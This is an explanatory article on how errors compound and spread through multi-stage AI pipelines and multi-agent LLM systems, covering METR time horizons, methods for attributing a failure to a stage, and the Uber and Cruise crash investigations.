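| Fault | 21% | 20% | 19% | 13% |
| Share retained | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| **Problem visible to all later stages** | | | | |
| No fault | 87% | 81% | 83% | 38% |
| Fault | 60% | 58% | 58% | 37% |
| Share retained | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
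| **One direct call, no pipeline** | 83% | 82% | 78% | 52% |

Accuracy under the fault rose by 23 to 39 percentage points when the later stages were given the problem. Most of the gain came from giving it to the first stage after the fault. On Qwen3-14B, giving the problem to that stage alone raised accuracy from 21% to 53%. This added about 60 tokens per problem to a pipeline that used about 918.

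Llama's high retention does not show robustness, because the pipeline solved only 20% of problems before the researchers planted any errors, and the drop to 13% afterward was too small to distinguish from chance. The evidence about recovery therefore comes from the other three models.

Showing some models the problem also helped when there was no fault. Qwen3-14B gained 39 points with the fault and 30 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of its benefit may have come from restoring information that the pipeline's own stages had lost. Phi-4 also gained 39 points with the fault, but nothing without it. In a three-stage version of the pipeline, all four models gained clearly more when the fault was present.

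### Why the extra text helped

Longer prompts might have helped because of their length rather than their content. To test this, Bu and colleagues replaced words in the problem with blanks, keeping the number of word slots the same. They divided accuracy under the fault by accuracy without the fault when the whole problem was visible. With every word blanked, this ratio was 0.22, 0.25, 0.22 and 0.37 for the four models, in the order of the table. It rose as more words became visible, reaching 0.69, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.96 with the full text. The blanked prompts had between 90% and 103% as many tokens as the full ones. On Phi-4, the blanked prompt was slightly longer than the full one but still gave much worse results, so length does not explain the recovery.

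Giving later stages more of the conversation did not make up for withholding the problem. When those stages could see the problem, adding the outputs of all earlier stages made no detectable difference for three models and lowered Llama's score by 7.5 points. Those outputs include the planted fault, so a longer history carries more of the error forward.

The researchers also added an inspector, an extra agent that checks the work. In pipelines with the fault, accuracy was 36 to 61 points higher with an inspector that could see the original problem than with one that could not. On both Qwen models, the inspector that could not see the problem changed no outcomes. In pipelines with no fault, it lowered Phi-4's accuracy by 19 points and Llama's by 13. The reply to LeCun therefore needs a condition, because these models repaired mistakes when they had something to check the work against, and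 asking for a check without that could lower accuracy.

The damage from the fault also depended on the task. Bu and colleagues applied the same procedure to six kinds of non-mathematical reasoning. Accuracy collapsed and then recovered on tasks that required the model to track a changing state, but barely changed on questions with only two possible answers. The fault was weaker on tasks whose intermediate text contained no numbers, so these results are not directly comparable with the arithmetic ones.

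### A pipeline against a single call

With no fault present, the four-stage pipeline that hid the problem from later stages scored below one direct call to the same model on three of the four models, by 27, 13 and 32 points. On Phi-4 the pipeline scored 6 points higher, which could be due to chance. When all the later stages could see the problem, only Llama's pipeline still scored clearly below a single call. The three-stage version roughly tied with a single call on every model.

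Splitting this task into stages therefore did not reliably improve accuracy, although a builder may need stages for other reasons, such as access to tools. The result can differ between tasks: in Santos's tax experiment, two to four workers seemed to do better than one.

Only two of the study's comparisons were confirmatory, meaning the researchers committed to the test before running it. With the fault present, one compared hiding the problem with showing it to all the later stages. The other compared fully blanked problems with fully visible ones. The two comparisons are not independent, because they use the same runs for the fully visible case. The single-call comparison, the inspectors and the three-stage pipeline were exploratory.

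Bu and colleagues fixed their analysis plan after seeing the accuracy curves for all four models but before computing any significance tests. The plan kept them from choosing a statistical procedure to suit the test results, but they already knew the direction of the effect. The size of the effect is stronger evidence. Even the smallest gain was 23 points, or 28 of the 120 problems, while rerunning the Qwen3-14B experiment changed at most four answers in any condition.

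The results may not carry over to stronger systems. All four models are small and ran with reasoning switched off, and Sinha and colleagues found that reasoning reduced self-conditioning. Each stage also sees only the previous stage's output, which makes recovery unusually hard and is not the default in any widely used agent framework.

### Several agents on one task

Some systems divide the work among several agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares such groups with single agents. In an *independent* arrangement, the agents work in parallel without communicating, and a final step combines their results. In a *centralised* one, an orchestrator divides the task and monitors progress. In a *decentralised* one, the agents exchange views until they reach a consensus.

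The study defines the *task-level error amplification factor* as the group's error rate divided by a single agent's. A value below 1 means coordination removes more errors than it adds. A separate *trace-level* factor uses token counts to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) quotes amplification factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised ones. These figures may well describe extra work, so they don't show that independent groups fail 17 times as often as a single agent. That ratio would be possible only if the single agent failed on less than 6% of tasks, since no group can fail more than 100% of the time.

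*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* also gives a simple model of why a central check helps. Suppose *n* agents each handle a separate part of a task and fail independently with probability *p*, and one surviving error spoils the result. If the orchestrator detects a share *d* of the errors, the group fails with probability

1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^n

If five agents each fail with probability p = 0.05, the group fails 23% of the time without a check, which is 4.5 times a single agent's failure rate. If the orchestrator catches three quarters of the errors, the group fails 6% of the time, or 1.2 times the single-agent rate. The 6% figure holds only if the orchestrator can tell a wrong result from a right one, which the blind inspectors in the arithmetic pipeline could not do.

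Errors can also spread by repetition. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a false statement in the instructions of the first agent in a group and recorded the share of agents that adopted it. In a chain, the share rose in steps as the statement reached one agent after another. In groups with more connections, an agent can receive the same false statement from several others. If each repetition has a 30% chance of making the agent adopt the statement, three repetitions have a 66% chance. The repetitions look like independent confirmation but come from one source, as do the question and the pages in the voice-search pipeline.

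An agent that fails openly does much less harm. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), agents share a store of messages and have no assigned jobs. The researchers took groups of healthy agents and added one that returned only error messages. With seven healthy agents, the score was 19.4% with or without the broken one, which contributed nothing to the shared store. The experiment doesn't show how the group would cope with an agent that posts plausible falsehoods.

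### A half-life for AI agents

The compounding argument also leads to a prediction about how single agents perform on long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has timed skilled people on many tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the time people need for tasks on which a curve fitted to the agent's results gives it a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not the time the agent spends on it.

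Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, where the minutes are those a human would need. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, calls this a *constant hazard rate*. The chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T)

where T is the 50% horizon. The agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

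In this model, the 50% horizon determines every other horizon. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 times as long, the 90% horizon about a seventh as long, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord suggested an explanation much like the product rule, in which a task consists of many subtasks and failing any one fails the whole task. If the model fits the data well, that would also suggest that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

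People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate predicts. In METR's data, human testers completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that took 12. A half-life of 1.5 hours would give only 0.4% at 12 hours (Ord gives 6.25%, which is the value for six hours). People may be better at correcting their mistakes, but Ord points out that averaging over testers of different ability would have a similar effect.

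### Testing the constant rate against METR's data

The ratio of the two horizons gives a direct test. The first row below comes from Ord's paper. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 are METR's, as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, and those for Claude Opus 4.6 come from METR (2026).

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
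| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | just over 1 hour | about 0.1 |
| Constant hazard rate | | | 0.32 |

All four ratios are below the prediction, and the newest model's is furthest below it. However, part of the gap comes from the way METR fits its curves. It models the chance of success on a task of length *t* as 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with length. This curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten it, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one.

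As a test, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though it now had more successes, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both extremes applied to Opus 4.6, the ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon would be close to 0.3, which is about what a constant hazard rate predicts. The ratio is therefore weak evidence against a constant hazard rate.

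The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A constant failure rate per minute of human time can't hold across that range, because an agent that completes 90% of 2-minute tasks would then complete only about 21% of 30-minute ones.

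In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord later gave up the hypothesis and concluded that the failure rate falls as an agent gets further into a task. The conclusion rests on a *Weibull* curve, exp(−(t/s)^κ), in which *s* sets the time scale and κ sets how the failure rate changes. The rate is constant if κ is 1 and declines if κ is smaller. Zhao reports published fits of κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. The fits for models imply horizon ratios between 0.15 and 0.28.

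### Why a falling curve does not reveal what happens within a task

Zhao shows that these fits don't support Ord's new conclusion either, because differences between tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 10 hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate within each task. The average success rate is 50% at 2.6 hours and 80% at about 0.64 hours, a ratio of 0.245. The failure rate seems to decline because most of the long tasks the agent still completes are the easier kind.

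Repeated runs show that tasks of similar length differ greatly in how reliably an agent completes them. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If task length alone determined the chance of success, six independent runs, METR's usual number, would all succeed or all fail on at most about 7% of these tasks. An agent's failure on a long task is therefore often due to something it can't do at all, rather than a build-up of random slips.

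Agreement between runs can also give information about the failure rate within a task. If that rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed in both of two runs of a one-hour task as in one run of an equally hard two-hour task, because the total risk is the same. Zhao generalises this to rates that rise or fall. In Zhao's model, published fits for four successes in a row imply a Weibull shape parameter of about 1.6 within tasks, which means a failure rate that rises as the agent proceeds.

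That estimate assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task, which was not true in Zhao's own experiments on artificial tasks. It also assumes that difficulty varies in the same way among short and long tasks. METR's data on completed runs therefore do not show whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they proceed. To find out, researchers need to record where in a run errors occur.

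### What growing horizons mean for the compounding argument

The newest 50% horizons are far longer than those in the table. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Under a constant hazard rate, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would mean an 80% horizon of 8.7 hours. If the 80% horizon were instead about a tenth of the 50% horizon, as it is for Opus 4.6, it would be about 2.7 hours.

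LeCun's formula doesn't rule out such growth, because it sets no lower limit on *e*. In Ord's model, the chance of failure per minute of the time a human would need for the task falls from 1.2% at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon to 0.04% at a horizon of 27 hours. The comparison is rough, since the tasks have changed, but a 27-fold fall is too large to fit the idea that compounding errors keep language models to short tasks. Better models may make fewer mistakes or repair more of them, and these explanations can't be distinguished by success rates alone.

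Compounding errors still limit reliability. Under a constant hazard rate, an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have a 99% chance of success only on tasks of up to 23 minutes. The 99% horizon would reach any given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does, or 22 months later at the current pace. Ord originally estimated this lag at about four years, based on a doubling time of 7 months.

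The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the differences between human testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

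Performance on METR's tasks may also overstate what agents can do in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's new tests include some tasks that require judgement, and progress on those tasks is less clear. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

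A long horizon is also weak evidence that an agent can complete a chain of many separate jobs without error. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could work on them in parallel. If a pipeline needs all 1,000 answers to be right, the product rule applies as it does to LeCun's tokens, and even an agent that solves 99.9% of such problems will usually get at least one wrong. Builders can improve those odds by checking results against the original data or by having several runs vote on each step.

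## Working out which stage caused a failure

The final output of a failed run rarely shows which stage caused the failure. Testing each stage separately isn't enough to identify it, because every stage after the faulty one can pass, as in the voice-search example. Developers learn more by changing one stage at a time and measuring the effect on the final output.

### Replacing a stage with a perfect one

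*Oracle substitution* replaces one stage's output with the true answer:

1. Run the whole pipeline on test cases with known final answers and record the score.
2. In every case, replace the output of one stage with the correct output, in the format that the next stage expects.
3. Run the later stages as usual and score the final output again.
4. Restore the stage, then repeat with other stages and with combinations of them.

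The rise in the score estimates how much a perfect version of the stage would add if nothing else changed. Variani and Riley ran this kind of test by giving human transcripts to a search engine, and Wu and colleagues did so by giving true disparities to their car detectors.

When a stage's output is replaced with the correct one to test whether that stage caused a failure, it can be hard to decide what counts as correct. Suppose a recogniser turns "scream painting" into "screen painting" and passes it to a search engine. The correct search results could be the best pages on painting screens or the pages about Munch that the user wanted. Inserting the pages about Munch also repairs the recogniser's mistake, so both stages' errors are counted against the search engine. Replacing the last stage's output with the right answer always gives a perfect score, which reveals nothing about that stage.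 To isolate a stage, the substitute should use only the information that the real stage receives.

Entanglement can also distort the result. If later stages have adapted to flawed input, correcting that input may raise the score too little, or even lower it, until someone retrains those stages.

### Replacing a stage with a naive one

The opposite test replaces a stage with a deliberately simple one, such as a search engine that returns the most popular pages whatever the query. The drop in the score shows how much the pipeline gains from the real stage. A stage can be essential even if improving it would barely raise the pipeline's score. A pipeline might score 80% as it is, 30% with a simple recogniser and 81% with a perfect one.

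*Quantifying contribution and propagation of error from computational steps* (Chowdhury, Magdon-Ismail and Yener, 2019) uses naive replacements for pipeline steps to separate the error a step causes directly from the error it passes on. The pipelines classified medical and materials-science images by extracting features, transforming them and assigning a class. Each of these three steps had two candidate algorithms. The naive replacements were, respectively, a standard pre-trained network, no transformation, and copying the class of the most similar training image.

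For each step, they calculated three differences in the final loss:

- ΔE_1 is the extra loss from picking the step's algorithm at random instead of using the best one, with the later steps optimised.
- ΔE_2 is the same difference with naive algorithms in all the later steps.
- ΔE_3 is the extra loss from making the later steps naive when this step is already naive.

They then assumed that a direct error α causes a propagated error γα, where γ is the *propagation factor*:

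ΔE_1 = α + γα

ΔE_2 = α + γ(α + ΔE_3)

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives the solution:

γ = (ΔE_2 − ΔE_1) / ΔE_3

α = ΔE_1 / (1 + γ)

If the three differences are 0.12, 0.14 and 0.10 (invented figures), then γ is 0.2, the direct error is 0.10 and the propagated error is 0.02.

Averaged over four datasets, most of the error was direct. Feature extraction contributed the most, and the propagation factor fell from the first step to the last. However, the equations work only if γ stays the same when naive algorithms replace the optimised ones. That is unlikely, since different algorithms usually have different error gains.

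ΔE_1 is also an odd measure of a step's error, because it measures how much the choice of algorithm matters. With two candidates, it is half the gap between the better and the worse one, so a step with two equally bad algorithms would score zero. A step with a low value could still gain a lot from a new algorithm.

### When two stages share the blame

Suppose a pipeline with two stages, A and B, succeeds in 60 of 100 cases. Developers rerun the 40 failures once with a perfect A, once with a perfect B, and once with both.

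| What makes the case succeed | Cases |
|---|---|
| No repair needed | 60 |
| Only a perfect A | 15 |
| Only a perfect B | 10 |
| Either one | 5 |
| Both together | 10 |

Making stage A perfect raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, and making only stage B perfect raises it to 75%. These gains of 20 and 15 points add up to 35, but repairing both stages gains 40. The sum double-counts the five cases that either repair alone would fix and leaves out the ten that need both.

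The credit for each stage depends on the order of repair. If developers repair A first, they gain 20 points, and repairing B then adds another 20. If they repair B first, they gain 15 points, and repairing A then adds 25. The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, averages each stage's gain over all orders. This gives A 22.5 points and B 17.5, which add up to the full 40.

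In this example, the rule splits every shared case equally. That is a reasonable convention, but no experiment could show that it divides the blame correctly. The resulting figures may also be the wrong ones for a decision. A team that can repair only one stage should compare 20 with 15, and a team that is certain to perfect B should expect 25 points from repairing A. The calculation also requires much more computation in long pipelines, because it needs a score for every combination of repairs, which means 8 scores for three stages and 1,024 for ten.

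### An image-captioning system repaired by hand

No repair in the example breaks a case, but some repairs in real pipelines do. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) found such cases when they used paid online workers to repair a 2015 image-captioning system. The system is long out of date, but the study shows the method clearly.

The system had three learned components. A visual detector listed words that might describe the image, and a language model wrote 500 likely captions from those words without seeing the image. A reranker then chose the caption that best fitted the image. Workers corrected the detector's lists, removed clumsy or nonsensical captions, and picked the best of the reranker's top ten. The researchers fed these corrections back into the system and had workers rate the captions it produced for 1,000 images.

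| Repair | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, all corrections | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

Repairing the reranker helped more than repairing the detector, which the designers had expected to be the best component to improve. The earlier components limited what repairing the reranker could achieve, because for 19.2% of the images, most workers found no suitable caption among the ten.

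Correcting the activities did not help because the language model could not always use the corrected words, and it produced captions such as "A woman holding an office". The drop of 0.7 points is only seven images and could be due to chance, but individual cases show how a correction can make a caption worse. In one, the detector had wrongly listed "computer" for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. When the list was corrected, the language model wrote about a person instead of a bear because it assigned a low probability to a bear in glasses.

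Repairing the language model added only 1.5 points, partly because workers could delete bad captions but could not write better ones. A perfect language model might have added much more. All the repairs and ratings cost $1,850, which is cheap compared with building three better components to find out which one matters.

### Errors that change the plan

Even without repairs, developers can measure a stage's errors by their effect on later stages. Standard scores for driving software mostly leave out this effect, so they can penalize missing a car behind as much as missing a car ahead, although only the latter may cause a crash.

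Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, propose a metric, TIP, that uses the car's own planner to weigh perception errors. The planner gives each possible plan *a* an expected utility EU, which is lower for collisions, hard braking and delays. Let p be the true scene, q the scene that the perception system reports, and a* the best plan for the true scene. The error changes the planner's preference for a* over another plan by

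Δ(a) = [EU(q, a*) − EU(q, a)] − [EU(p, a*) − EU(p, a)]

TIP is the lowest value of Δ(a) among the plans considered. It is zero if the error does not weaken the case for the best plan against any alternative.

In the paper's example, a car two metres wide approaches a traffic cone that stands two to three metres to one side of the car's centre line. The perception system places the cone within one metre of the line. Hitting the cone has a utility of −10 and braking hard −5. Driving on is better than braking by 5 in the true scene but worse by 5 in the reported scene, so TIP is −10. Placing the cone five metres away would have been an equally large error, but TIP would have been zero.

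The metric can rate an error about a distant object as worse than one about a nearby object. Li and Yang tested a car that travels at 14 metres per second and needs about 30 metres to stop. Missing a stationary vehicle 30 metres ahead got the worst score, because the car could just have stopped in time if it had detected the vehicle. Missing one 20 metres ahead got a less severe score, because the car would have crashed anyway.

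Li and Yang also asked ten drivers to compare pairs of real scenes in which two metrics disagreed about which perception error was worse. The drivers agreed with TIP 82% of the time when it was compared with the standard nuScenes detection score, and 61% of the time when it was compared with a metric based on changes in the planned route. When the researchers trained a detector for 15 rounds, the nuScenes score tended to keep rising, but TIP hardly improved after the seventh. These results support TIP, although the drivers judged how serious the errors looked, not whether they caused accidents. TIP also depends on the quality of the planner, so if the planner ignored cyclists, TIP would give a missed cyclist a score of zero.

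A simpler method keeps an existing error measure and multiplies each error by a weight. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, base the weight on how steeply a planning cost changes with the predicted position. They compare two forecasts that are equally far from the truth, one of which veers into the car's path. Their formula gives this forecast a weight of 1.33 and the harmless one a weight of 1. (The paper says the first scores 25% higher, but it is the second that scores 25% lower.)

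Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, measure *regret*, which is how much better the robot's best plan in hindsight would have been than the plan it followed. From 96 simulated driving scenes, they picked the 20 with the highest regret and the 20 with the largest forecast errors. Only seven scenes were on both lists, and about four would be expected by chance. Further training on 20 high-regret scenes reduced the collision penalty by 65% in new high-regret scenes, compared with 33% for 20 random scenes. These results come from only three test scenes, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The method also assumes that the planner makes the best possible use of the forecasts, so it cannot reveal a fault in the planner.

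### Finding the decisive step in an agent's log

Chains of language-model agents are harder to test by substitution, because their steps vary from run to run and there is no perfect agent to substitute. Researchers have therefore asked language models to read the log of a failed run and name the step at fault. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call this step the *decisive error* and define it as the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts needed 84 hours to label them, about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels.

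When steps share the blame for a failure, the definition always assigns it to the earliest one. If A comes before B in the earlier example, A gets the blame for the five cases that either repair would fix. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the steps after the corrected one are themselves corrected, so A gets the ten cases that need both repairs as well. That makes 30 failures for A and 10 for B, compared with 22.5 and 17.5 under the Shapley value. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a decisive error by rerunning the system after the correction. The ten cases that need both repairs might then have no decisive error, because B would fail again after A was corrected.

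Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using GPT-4o as the judge: showing it the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time, or repeatedly asking it which half contained the mistake. Averaged over all settings, the best method for finding the agent responsible was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for finding the step where the mistake occurred was right 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for random guessing.

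Two studies from October 2026 show how far scores have risen since. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) prompted five newer commercial models directly with the question, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a longer procedure. In the table, short logs average about 9 steps and long logs about 29. The best figures for agent and step can come from different models or methods.

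| Judge | Logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | Short | 29% | 19% |
| GPT-4o, best method | Short | 54% | 26% |
| Best of five newer models | Short | 67% | 52% |
| Random guessing | Long | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, best method | Long | 55% | 9% |
| Best of five newer models | Long | 82% | 39% |
| DeFA with GLM-5.2 | All | 72% | 53% |

DeFA first maps which earlier results each step used. It then marks suspicious steps, traces their errors back to their sources and forward to later steps, and chooses the step whose correction would most plausibly have made the run succeed. In one log, an agent fetched a table of film rankings at step 12, a second agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* when it compared two lists at step 16, and step 19 gave the answer as five films instead of six. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the cause.

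DeFA's advantage is mainly precision. Given the whole log at once, the same model found the exact step in only 18% of cases, but it came within three steps in 69%, compared with 72% for DeFA. A developer who reads the surrounding steps anyway may not need the longer procedure. Exact answers could matter more when software acts on them. Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's diagnoses into a system that writes instructions for agents, and accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 points higher than with the system's usual feedback.

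On 300 text logs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, DeFA found the right step in 80% of cases. This benchmark uses deliberately planted errors, so its labels are more certain. But planted errors may also be easier to find, since a model shown the whole log at once already found 70% of them.

Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the labels. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts labelled the same logs independently and disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept writing code. The paper concludes that the poor early results came largely from benchmarks that allow only one answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because scores on Who&When have risen sharply with the same kind of single-answer labels. But if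 experts often disagree, a judge that names a different step from the label may still be right.

Developers can also combine many uncertain judgements. GPT-4o was usually wrong about which step caused a failure, but all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in one widely used system. That may be enough to decide which agent to improve first.

### Sorting failures by type

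Cemri and colleagues (2025) classified failures by type instead of location. Their Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) has 14 types in three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives their shares of failures as 41.77% for specification problems, such as ambiguous prompts, 36.94% for agents working at cross purposes, and 21.30% for inadequate checks on results.

Cemri and colleagues, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), argued that better base models would not be enough to remove all these failures, because even capable agents can fail in a badly organised group. The choice of model still matters. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to its own agents' runs with three models, and Gemini 3 Flash consistently had fewer failures than the other two. In those runs, failures of checking were also a strong sign that the whole task would fail.

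These shares show how common each type is, not how many runs would succeed if that type were fixed. In the captioning system, most captions with language mistakes also had other problems, so correcting the language alone helped little. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) similarly allows several labels for each failure because a failure's causes can interact.

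One failure type in the taxonomy, inadequate checking of outputs, matches how overconfidence builds up in a pipeline. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that gave a confident probability even though no later stage had checked whether the upstream evidence had any substance.

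## Failures recorded in deployed pipelines

Few operators of deployed systems publish enough detail for outsiders to trace an error from one stage to the next. The fullest public record concerns a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when a test car running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's logs. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists what the software computed about her in the 5.6 seconds before impact.

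### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

The software detected an object, labelled it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", predicted its path, and adjusted the car's route to avoid it. It based the prediction on the object's tracking history (its previous positions) and a goal typical of its label, such as driving along the lane for a vehicle in a traffic lane. The software assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", treated it as stationary, and ignored it unless it lay directly in the car's path.

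Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its history, so it had no earlier positions from which to work out a direction. In Tempe this happened repeatedly:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and along the next lane, alternating |
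| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Until the last moments, the software predicted either that she was standing still or that she was moving along the next lane, neither of which would put her in front of the car. It never labelled her a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to her crossing where there was no crosswalk. The design made no allowance for people who do this.

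After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. That change alone might not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had a little history but still predicted travel along the lane, as the goals for vehicles and bicycles implied. A longer history might have outweighed the wrong goal, but there is no way to tell from the logs.

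The car would have had enough time to stop if the prediction had been right. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and needed 1.4 seconds to reach that rate. Within those limits, a full stop from 44.6 mph takes about 42 metres, a distance the car covered in 2.1 seconds at that speed. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but identified the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

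Uber's self-driving system then did nothing for one second. Uber had programmed this pause, called action suppression, so that the software could verify a hazard or the human operator could take over. The operator got no alert when the pause began. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the pause because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. A later stage of the pipeline therefore compensated for the expected mistakes of earlier ones, which used up most of the remaining time.

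When the pause ended, the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision. In that case, the software was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. Local police estimated that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road. At that rate, it could have stopped in about 21 metres, and 22 metres remained when the software recognised the emergency. Even if the brakes had taken 0.2 seconds to respond, the car would have hit her at roughly 14 mph instead of 39. Uber later changed this rule too, so that the software brakes as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a crash.

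The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone, rather than the software. She had looked down towards the phone 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

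The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic because the simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally.

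### A frontal collision recorded as a side impact

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath it. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why, and Cruise (2024) published a redacted copy of the analysis. Exponent traced the second movement through five steps:

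1. Just before the impact, the pedestrian was so low and close that the car's own body hid most of her from the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light. Only her raised leg was in view, bent towards the next lane.
2. The tracking data therefore put her in the wrong position.
3. The collision detector registered the impact, looked up that position and concluded that she had hit the side of the car.
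4. A side impact called for a milder response than a frontal one. Instead of an emergency stop, the software chose to pull over and stop in the outermost lane.
5. The car was already in that lane, but the map had the wrong label for the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position as a stopping place.

The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then dragged the pedestrian about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph. Her body was obstructing its movement, so one wheel's rotation no longer matched the others', and the software treated the mismatch as a fault and stopped the car. It still had not detected a person underneath. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the manoeuvre could otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres.

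Besides the position error, which caused harm, the software had been losing and regaining the label "pedestrian" since shortly after the first collision. Exponent concluded that the unstable label did not contribute to the second movement, because the collision detector treated everything other than a vehicle or large object as a vulnerable person. The damage from a labelling error depended on what the next stage used the label for, and in Tempe an unstable label had erased the pedestrian's history.

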